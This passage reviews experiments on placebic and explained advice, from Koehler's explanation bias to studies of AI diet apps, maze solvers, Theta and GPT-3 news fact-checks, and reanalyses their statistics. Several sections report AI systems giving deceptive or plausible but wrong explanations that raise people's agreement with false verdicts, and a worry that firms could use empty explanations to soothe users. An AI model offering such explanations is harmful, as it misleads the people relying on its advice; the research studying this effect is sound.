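The picture experiments also matter because they measured agreement with a claim, whereas the experiments on irrelevant sentences measured how good an explanation seemed. In the latter, both Fernandez-Duque and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues told participants beforehand that the findings were solid. A reader can find an explanation more satisfying without becoming any surer that what it explains is true. So these experiments show that irrelevant neuroscience can make an explanation seem better, but not whether it would change anyone's mind about a disputed claim.

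### Treating a claim as true for a moment

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people explain or imagine how a claim might be true and then become more confident that it is. In a classic experiment published by John Carroll in 1978, some people imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the voters from the exercise.

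Koehler's account of this is that a person explaining why Carter might win first assumes that he does, then checks how well that assumption fits what she knows. Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon, for example, fits a Carter victory. The assumption affects how she frames the question, how she weighs the evidence and what further information she looks for. She doesn't give a Ford victory the same treatment, so it seems less likely than it should.

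On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as if it were true, including imagining it, should raise their confidence in it, so explanation has no special effect. The account also differs from the script hypothesis, on which people agree because they don't examine the reason, since Koehler's subjects do think about the claim, but only from one side.

It is less clear how far this applies to explanations that people receive from others. The people in Koehler's review did the explaining or imagining themselves, whereas a reader can skim an explanation without entertaining it. Tešić and Hahn, citing Koehler among others, write that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for an event raises confidence in it. But an explanation from someone else usually also provides information, so greater confidence may be a reasonable response to its content.

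Koehler's account suggests one way an empty reason could persuade someone who is paying attention. "This applicant is a poor risk because lending to him would be unsafe" adds nothing, but it might lead a loan officer to suppose that the applicant is a poor risk and look through the file for signs of it. In a three-condition experiment, her agreement would count as a presence effect, even though she was convinced by evidence she found herself. To check, researchers could ask some officers to explain, before they decide, why the same applicant might be a good risk. If one-sided thinking caused the effect, this step should weaken it.

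## Empty explanations in a diet app and later controls

People in the photocopier experiment responded to a stranger, and those in the neuroscience studies rated written explanations. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) instead had people decide whether to follow advice from software, using the same three conditions as the 1978 experiment. To their knowledge, this was the first such user study.

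Their 30 participants, all with a background in IT, used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least and wanted to eat something else if that didn't affect the result too much. Participants typed in her details, and the app showed a recommended meal and two alternatives for each of breakfast, lunch and dinner. The recommended lunch was a salad. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance, so the app had no working algorithm.

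Ten people used the app without explanations, ten read placebic explanations and ten read real ones. One placebic text was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version said that the algorithm would work out the mother's calorie and nutritional needs and build a plan from them. The real explanations also included how certain the system was about a recommendation. After choosing the meals, everyone filled in a questionnaire.

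| People out of ten who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Only the first row is about behaviour. It gives a presence effect of 40 percentage points and a content effect of zero, but with ten people per group, neither estimate is precise. For the presence effect, Fisher's exact test comparing 0 out of 10 with 4 out of 10 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. The content effect could be anywhere from roughly −40 to +40 points. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests and described their results as a tendency.

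The effect on ratings was clearer. The same exact test, comparing 2 out of 10 with 9 out of 10, gives a p-value below 0.01. Both explanation groups had higher median ratings than the control group on every question about trust except whether the information was believable. Eight of the ten people who read placebic texts also felt that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, though the texts didn't describe this.

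Some of this gap may exist because the control group had heard nothing about the algorithm and so had nothing to judge. Seven of the group's ten members were neutral on whether the algorithm gave truthful information.

### A promise in the empty text

One of the placebic texts was not empty, because it included a promise. When the app showed its meals, the placebic group read that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the reason given was that the algorithm had calculated it. The real-explanation group read the same promise with a better reason. The control group could see which meal the app recommended but was not told that it would give the best result.

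The researchers had described the mother as willing to accept salad if avoiding it meant losing too much progress, so that promise about which meal gave the best result was evidence on the question participants had to decide. The difference between the control and placebic groups therefore includes an effect of content.

The participants' reasons suggest that they noticed the promise. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Three others said they knew the algorithm promised a better result with the salad but did not want to override her preferences. The remaining three thought they had too little information to disregard what she liked. People can misreport their reasons, but these answers describe weighing a claim against a preference, which the script hypothesis does not predict.

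A cleaner test would have given everyone the promise and added "since it was calculated by the algorithm" only for the placebic group. It would also have needed many more people. The experiment is weak evidence that an empty reason changes what people choose, and somewhat better evidence that a few lines of text about an algorithm raise people's ratings of it.

### The placebic baseline

The diet app study's more lasting contribution was Eiband and colleagues' suggestion that researchers who test an explanation should compare it with a placebic one as well as with no explanation.

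The proposal also responds to the computer scientist Adrian Weller, who feared in 2017 that a company might offer "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". Eiband and colleagues quote him and compare this to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people into acting against their own interests. But they also see a possible honest use for placebic text, as a placeholder until an app knows enough about a new user to give a real explanation.

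A study with a placebic baseline still needs a group without explanations, because researchers can't calculate the presence effect without one. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) instead recommended that every study of advice from language models use advice without an explanation as its baseline. The two proposals are compatible because the three-condition design includes both baselines.

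The placebic text should also be as long as the informative one, which is difficult because text without information tends to be short. In the diet app, one placebic request for the mother's age, weight and height is 14 words long in English translation, and the informative version is 42. If the informative explanations had done better, their length could have been the reason.

Few researchers have taken up the proposal. In 2025, Shymanski and colleagues called placebic explanations underused and summarised the studies they knew of. By their account, Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had. Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Of the studies they summarised, the most favourable to a presence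 effect was a 2024 study by Pias and colleagues, in which people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave a placebic explanation than when it gave none. The published results therefore conflict on whether an empty reason from a machine has any effect.

### Satisfaction and learning

The two experiments by Shymanski and colleagues, on chess and on Social Security, used placebic texts that really were close to empty. In the chess experiment, 96 people answered a final survey. The researchers expected the three groups to differ in their satisfaction with the practice session and the program, but found no detectable difference. If anything, the group without explanations was the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues claim in their abstract to demonstrate that most explanations raise satisfaction, but they accept in their discussion that the data do not support this.

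They suspect that the explanations annoyed people. The rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, which interrupted the players who received explanations but not the control group. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of an explanation and an interruption, and the interruptions could have hidden a real liking for explanations.

The groups differed more clearly in performance than in their survey answers. Players solved practice puzzles with the program's help and then test puzzles without it. Their scores combined speed with the number of moves. On the test, the informative group averaged 0.129, the placebic group 0.102 and the control group 0.110, and the effect of content was significant (p ≈ 0.02). During practice, the placebic group had the highest average and scored significantly better than the control group, but its average fell by 21%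 between practice and test. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty texts gave players confidence without teaching them anything.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the player did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Most players also contributed several attempts. If the analysis treated each attempt as independent, as the description suggests, its p-values are too small.

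The Social Security experiment had more people and a simpler analysis. It found no significant benefit from placebic explanations, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a year or more in average error between the placebic and control groups. This is stronger evidence against a presence effect on learning than a non-significant result alone.

The ratings in that experiment partly reflected how well people had just done. Participants answered the survey after the test, which had shown them their errors and their bonus money. Those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (error and satisfaction correlated at −0.39) and rated the explanations' explanatory power higher (−0.32). Satisfaction with the program itself was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). A person who did well by luck or prior knowledge might therefore have given an empty explanation a good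 rating.

Neither experiment can show whether an empty explanation makes people follow bad advice, because the program's recommendations were always correct.

### Explanations that are worse than empty

Other researchers have used control texts that are irrelevant, invented or plainly wrong, which readers may count against the system. If such a text fails to persuade, its bad content may have cancelled out any effect of having an explanation at all. Three experiments of this kind, one from 2019 and two from 2023, are now dated because their participants had far less experience with AI systems than people have today, and the explanations in the later two came partly from early versions of ChatGPT.

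*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students looked at 40 pictures that a simulated program had labelled as cats or dogs. Some saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes marking the parts of the picture the program had supposedly used. The boxes covered features such as eyes, ears and snouts in the meaningful version, and mostly background or patches of fur in the meaningless one. The program was right on either 95% or 70% of the pictures. Afterwards, the students predicted whether it would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and then estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

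Students who had seen meaningless boxes had lower expectations of the program, on both measures, than students who had seen no boxes, although both groups had seen it perform equally well. Meaningful boxes did not raise expectations above those of the control group. If the presence of an explanation were enough to impress people, both kinds of box should have raised expectations.

The meaningless boxes were not placebic, though. A student who learns that a program recognises dogs by the grass behind them has a good reason to doubt it, however accurate it has been so far. Nourani and colleagues point out that such boxes might even be faithful, since real programs sometimes rely on backgrounds. The researchers also asked the students to rate the boxes on every picture, which made it hard to accept them without thinking. The experiment measured only opinions about accuracy. It could not measure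 reliance, because nobody needed advice on whether an animal was a cat.

Sergeeva and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance. They showed 300 people in the United States ten statements about health and asked how sure they were that each was true or false, from −10 to 10. A simulated AI fact-checker then gave its verdict, which was wrong for half the statements, and people could revise their answers. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw an implausible explanation, which might mention cats when the statement was about humans, support the opposite conclusion or be deliberately vague. A third group saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers had prompted it to argue both sides, and they showed the argument that matched the verdict.

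The paper gives results for each statement separately. Averaged over all ten, they come to:

| Group | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides, or took a side for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57.5% | 24% |
| Implausible explanation | 59.6% | 25% |
| Plausible explanation | 68.8% | 35% |

Implausible explanations persuaded about 2 percentage points more people than a bare verdict did, and plausible explanations persuaded about 9 points more than implausible ones. Implausible explanations did detectably better than the bare verdict on only one of the ten statements, while plausible ones did so on five. This pattern is consistent with an effect of content and little or no effect of presence, although some of the implausible texts were so bad that they may have put readers off. Of the people who received them, 42% complained about the quality of the advice.

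The paper's results support the claim that an AI's verdict persuades many people even without an explanation, though its title could suggest that any explanation will do. The experiment found a large effect from showing advice, but not from adding an explanation. The size of the advice effect is hard to estimate because no group rated the statements twice without seeing a verdict, and some people may change an answer simply because they are asked again.

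The plausible explanations were also the most harmful when the AI's verdict was wrong, because people responded to their misleading arguments. The AI got five statements wrong. Before people saw its advice, their average answer was on the right side for three of them. Wrong verdicts alone moved none of these three averages to the wrong side. Adding implausible explanations moved one, and adding plausible explanations moved all three.

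People's reported trust in the system correlated only weakly with how far they changed their minds. The correlation averaged about 0.3 for people who saw only verdicts and less than 0.2 for those who read plausible explanations. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that a plausible explanation lets people judge the argument itself, so someone can distrust the system and still find merit in its argument.

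### Bogus reasons for song-contest predictions

In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), participants' ratings did not match their behaviour. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten past Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, based on the lyrics and a 20-second clip. They then saw predictions from an imaginary AI called ABBA-cadabra, which was right half the time, and could change their answers.

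Half of the participants also got an explanation for each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to write an explanation. They call the results bogus explanations, meaning plausible but entirely unfaithful ones. The explanations are far from placebic, because a typical one gave a substantive reason, that a song about starting a new life would appeal to many people.

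Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who weren't given them. Spillner and colleagues report this as slightly less willingness to follow the AI, but the difference is three people (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.6). People in both groups switched about 8% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first answer. The explanations had no measurable effect on behaviour, but so few people switched that the experiment had little chance of detecting a decrease.

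The two groups also differed before anyone saw a prediction. The group that would later get explanations spent longer on its first answers and got 70% of them right, compared with 63% in the other group. People who have thought harder and know more about the songs have less reason to change their minds.

The group with explanations was more sceptical that the AI could pick the next winner of the contest, yet it scored higher on a trust questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed that questionnaire, so the higher trust may not be real. Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. None pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, even though participants had been told that the AI used only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

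A 2026 study by Spillner and others also found that people's stated trust did not match how much they relied on a system, according to Lukassen and colleagues.

### Confidence in language models

Lukassen and colleagues ran the most recent of these placebic controls, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people. They concluded from 2,730 judgments in five experiments that explanations raised the models' confidence because text was present, regardless of its content.

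The placebic control accounts for 600 of those judgments. The models received a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use and the data behind it, then estimated the size of the forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some received no written explanation, some received the explanation for that forecast, and some received one for a different week.

| Condition | Correct estimates | Average confidence |
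|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Explanation for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |

The mismatched explanation increased confidence about two thirds as much as the real one, and neither detectably improved accuracy. But the increases were small, and the comparison between the mismatched explanation and none fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant either, but that doesn't rule out an effect of content. In another of the five experiments, a real explanation did not significantly increase confidence compared with none.

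A mismatched explanation also differs from an empty one because it gives reasons that apply to a different week and may contradict the data in front of the reader. A model that becomes more confident after reading it has failed to detect the mismatch, which is a different error from treating a sentence that adds nothing as support.

The largest effect on what the models decided came from a task without a placebic control. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the forecasts became unreliable, then asked the models which forecasts they could rely on. The models identified 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a written explanation and 15% with one. These explanations described the altered data as if it made sense, so their content may well have been what misled the models.

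## AI advice with and without an explanation

Few researchers use a placebic control, so most evidence about explained advice comes from experiments that compare advice with and without an explanation. These experiments can measure only the explanation's total effect, but many count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, which gives some clue to how the explanation worked.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a problem with earlier studies in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the software's help, but the software alone was right 87% of the time. When software is that much better than its users, anything that makes people agree with it more often, including blind trust, will raise their accuracy.

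Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Each of 1,626 online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that one of the researchers had prepared. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and another for a high score. On the reviews, nobody could earn the second bonus by always following the AI.

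On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding an explanation did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because each person saw only eight wrong recommendations about reviews or seven about law questions, and the paper reports no significance test for this pattern.

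### Why equal persuasion is not proof

This is the pattern to expect if explanations persuade without informing, because an empty reason should push people towards good and bad advice alike.

An explanation need not raise acceptance of right and wrong advice equally. Suppose people who see no explanation accept 95% of the 42 right recommendations about beer and 45% of the eight wrong ones, so they decide correctly 88.6% of the time. If an explanation raises those rates to 96% and 52%, accuracy is 88.3%. These acceptance rates are invented, but they show how a general increase in agreement can leave accuracy almost unchanged. People already accept nearly all the right advice, so most of the extra agreement is with wrong advice.

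But the same pattern could have other causes. The explanations for wrong answers to the law questions were real arguments for those answers. Someone who read one carefully and found it convincing was responding to its content, even though that content was misleading. The highlighting in the reviews could also mislead by directing attention. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, but only the praise is highlighted, a reader may stop before the end. Some participants said they used the highlights to read faster.

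A third kind of explanation in the study counts against a simple presence effect. Some people saw highlighting for both possible answers, so they had more explanation than people who saw highlighting for one. In a pilot with the beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that this two-sided version did less to increase reliance on wrong advice. In the main study, people who saw both sides were also less likely to agree with the AI's low-confidence answers. If the presence of an explanation persuaded people by itself, the two-sided version should have worked at least as well.

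Bansal and colleagues link their result to Koehler's 1991 review, which they cite as showing that people agree with explanations they hear even when they are wrong. The review gives only indirect support because its subjects produced the explanations themselves.

Participants' comments suggest that few of them used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as designers hope people will. In a sample of comments that the researchers coded, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them for this purpose.

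### Answers from a language model

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and they write fluently whether or not they are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how such responses affect people who don't know the answer themselves. They had 308 adults in the United States each answer eight two-choice questions in August 2024, with help from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

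The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations. To write the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Each explanation was a paragraph of up to 180 words.

| Theta gave | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
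|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Across answers with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with Theta by about 9 percentage points when Theta was right and 7 points when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but this study used newer technology and questions that people could not easily answer for themselves.

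The explanations had a much larger effect on ratings. When Theta gave no sources, people rated how well it justified its right answers 2.58 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.52 with one. For wrong answers, the ratings were 2.81 and 5.51, so people were as satisfied with the justification of wrong answers as of right ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, and 28% after an answer with one.

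Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer. Nobody recorded an answer before seeing Theta's, so the percentages overstate how many people Theta persuaded. The differences between rows are more reliable evidence because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

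This study also had no placebic group. The explanation for a wrong answer was a paragraph of apparent facts supporting it. A reader who can't check those facts has some reason to become more confident, and will do so whether the answer is right or wrong. People who attend closely to content can therefore produce the same results as people who notice only that a reason is given.

### Contradictions that some readers noticed

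Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, which offers a partial way around this problem. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not. Someone who noticed only that an explanation was present would agree equally often in both cases, so at least some participants must have used the content. If everyone who spotted a contradiction rejected the answer, and everyone else agreed as often as they did with consistent explanations, then about one reader in six spotted it. This is a rough minimum, because some people may have seen the contradiction and agreed anyway.

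Seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Some may have skimmed, and others may have read the figures without working out the fraction. Across the versions with and without sources, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so adding a self-contradictory one changed agreement little. Many readers may have found the rest of the paragraph persuasive while a minority caught the error, or the presence of a reason may have made up for its bad content.

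A placebic explanation would help separate these possibilities. Theta could have written, "Yes, because Brazil accounts for more than two thirds of the continent's population." If that sentence produced more agreement than a bare answer, the presence effect would be real in this setting.

Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions, which weakens the comparison. The contradictions occurred in three questions whose wrong answers may already have been less believable. The right test would give people consistent and inconsistent explanations for the same wrong answer. However, Kim and colleagues report that an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, with only 16 people in each condition, also found that explanations increased overreliance and that inconsistencies reduced it.

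### Explanations compared with sources

Sources affected people differently from explanations. Links to real and mostly accurate pages raised agreement with right answers by 6 points when there was no explanation, and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. The links gave people evidence independent of Theta. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. The people who chose to click may have been more careful anyway.

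Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no links, and several said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. So the presence of links may itself persuade people, which would do harm if the links led to irrelevant or invented pages.

Whether explanations or sources serve people better depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time, and people averaged 53% correct with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the agreement rates in the table held for a more accurate system, explanations and sources would lead to equally accurate decisions when the system was right about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations would lead to more correct decisions because they make people agree more, and they would mislead people only on the rare occasions when the system was wrong. Theta was much less accurate than the language models of 2024, let alone those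 of 2026, so the advantage of sources in this experiment may not carry over to ordinary use.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Many treated its explanations as at least partly a report of how it had reached its answer. For some, the step-by-step format of its answers to mathematical questions encouraged this view. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one described the model as trained to produce text that looks like an explanation. Readers can therefore give an argument for an answer more credit because they mistake it for an account of how the system reached that answer.

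### When checking is cheap

The main reply to these findings is that they come from tasks in which checking an explanation was about as much work as doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against the benefit of getting it right. Agreeing blindly takes no effort, so people will often agree without reading an explanation that saves them little work. If the explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone, they should use it and catch more mistakes.

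To test this, the researchers ran five studies with 731 people in all. Participants looked at a maze with four possible exits and had to find the one they could reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

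Explanations reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but had no detectable effect in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so they were right about the direction of the effect but not about the maze size at which it begins.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use. Some people got the path as a long written list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right, down". In the medium and hard mazes, people accepted more wrong advice with these lists than with highlighted paths. In a later study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though that is a very small group.

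The written lists also help test whether an explanation persuades by its presence. They had the form of an explanation, but few people would want to trace dozens of steps through a maze. If having an explanation were persuasive in itself, people should have accepted more wrong advice with a list than with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference at any level of difficulty. They had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only a few wrong suggestions, so they could have missed a small effect. The lists also contained information that a patient reader could have used to find the error. Even so, this comparison comes closer to testing presence than most experiments without a placebic group.

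In another study, participants also accepted less wrong advice when they earned 50 cents for each maze they got right than when they earned 1 cent. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to have an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written list. These choices suggest that people notice how much work an explanation saves them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they respond only to its form.

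The mazes were a favourable test of this account because they had one right answer, required no specialist knowledge, and came with wrong explanations that always contained a visible mistake. Wrong explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues were not guaranteed to contain one, since a well-written paragraph in favour of a false answer may contain no contradiction.

### Reasons that let people verify

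*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Their aim is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Colouring a map-like network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each pair of neighbours. A highlighted path makes a maze solution similarly easy to check. If the path crosses a wall, that route fails, but another might still work. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit would be little help, because people would need the shortest paths to all three.

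On this view, the form of an explanation matters less than whether a reader can use it to verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its opening praise, the same form of explanation doesn't let the reader verify the answer, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

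Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets people check the AI's advice. They accept that faithful explanations have other uses, such as finding faults in a model.

Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the advice and the AI's confidence without an explanation. The division is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. A stronger test would have other researchers rate how easily each explanation can be checked before anyone sees how participants performed.

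Their argument also implies that agreeing with wrong advice is not a reliable sign of carelessness. Suppose a loan officer receives two applications with identical details, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does. If she accepted both predictions, the usual definition counts the first acceptance as appropriate and the second as overreliance, although she couldn't have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's, given what she could know. By that standard, some of the people who accepted Theta's wrong answers behaved sensibly, because they couldn't answer the question themselves and Theta, which the researchers had described as similar to ChatGPT, gave specific reasons.

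### Easy decisions and hard ones

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite of the maze result. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most strongly for and against its answer.

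The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8. The score is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when their answers are spread evenly across the five professions, as they would be if people guessed. If 80% choose the same profession, the score is 0.25.

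The highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice when the decision was easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlighting may have increased overreliance. This last finding is tentative because most biographies scored between 0.4 and 0.5 for difficulty, and even the most difficult scored only 0.66, which means that nearly half of the people still agreed on its answer.

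The conflict with the maze studies arises partly because "hard" means different things in the two tasks. A large maze takes effort to solve, but it has one clear solution that a highlighted path makes easy to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two professions both seem plausible, and highlighting a few words doesn't settle which is right. If the biography is clearly about a surgeon, though, a reader can see at once when the AI has relied on the wrong words.

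This reconciliation fits the verification argument better than it fits the effort-based account. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks because reviews were so easy to judge that explanations could save little effort. Explanations could save little effort on the easy biographies too, yet they helped there. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy decisions.

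Their result may explain an exception in the earlier study. On the book reviews, unlike the other two tasks, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were ones that people working alone rarely made. Bansal and colleagues thought that participants had seen the AI make obvious errors and learned to ignore it. Alternatively, a highlight on the wrong words may expose a mistake to a reader who already has the right answer.

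When explanations lower people's agreement with wrong advice, that is evidence that people read them. Evidence for a presence effect has to come from harder decisions, where readers lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. A plausible but mistaken argument is also most likely to persuade by its content in those decisions, so a placebic control (an explanation that gives no real information) would be most useful there.

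### Making people stop and think

If people often accept explained advice because they don't engage with it, designers could try to make them engage. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos did this with "cognitive forcing functions", program features that prompt people to think analytically, such as a delay before the explanation appears. These features reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing explanations alongside the advice.

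So the people who got ordinary explanations accepted some wrong advice they could have rejected with more thought. That fits the idea that a reason can persuade when nobody examines it. But people who have to stop and think may instead spend longer on the problem itself and find the answer without the explanation. The result does not show which happened. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the forcing functions also made people accept less of the right advice, which suggests that part of the effect was general caution.

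People with a high need for cognition got most of the benefit. The versions with which people performed best were also the ones they preferred and trusted least, which is another reason for Herman's caution about judging designs by user ratings.

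## Explanations that differ in truth, logic, length and wording

Researchers can also compare explanations that differ in one property, such as truth or length. These comparisons can test the stronger claim that any reason will do, though they can't measure the presence effect. If any reason would do, people would respond the same way to reasons that support a conclusion and reasons that don't.

### True and false reasons

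In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label of "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. The feedback was honest for some headlines and deceptive for others, with true headlines labeled false or false ones labeled true.

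GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They ended up with 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two sets did not differ detectably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so these features of form probably don't explain the results.

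The paper's regression coefficients imply these average ratings after feedback:

| Headline and feedback | Label only | Label and explanation | Extra movement towards the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest feedback | 1.68 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| True headline, honest feedback | 3.62 | 3.77 | 0.15 |
| False headline, deceptive feedback | 2.39 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| True headline, deceptive feedback | 2.61 | 2.36 | 0.25 |

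The label had a larger effect than the explanation. Compared with an honest label, a deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation to the deceptive label moved ratings by another quarter of a point.

Danry and colleagues describe the extra effect of deceptive explanations as 0.32 points for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones, but these are interaction terms, and describing them this way makes the effect sound larger than it was. Explanations widened the gap between honest and deceptive feedback by 0.32 points on false headlines (0.07 + 0.25) and by 0.40 points in the opposite direction on true headlines. The −0.72 is the difference between these two changes (−0.40 − 0.32).

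In a parallel experiment, 610 people judged trivia statements. Deceptive labels again had a large effect, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues, in which most of the persuasive effect came from the AI's verdict without an explanation.

### Why deceptive explanations persuaded more

Among people who saw explanations, deceptive ones changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news does.

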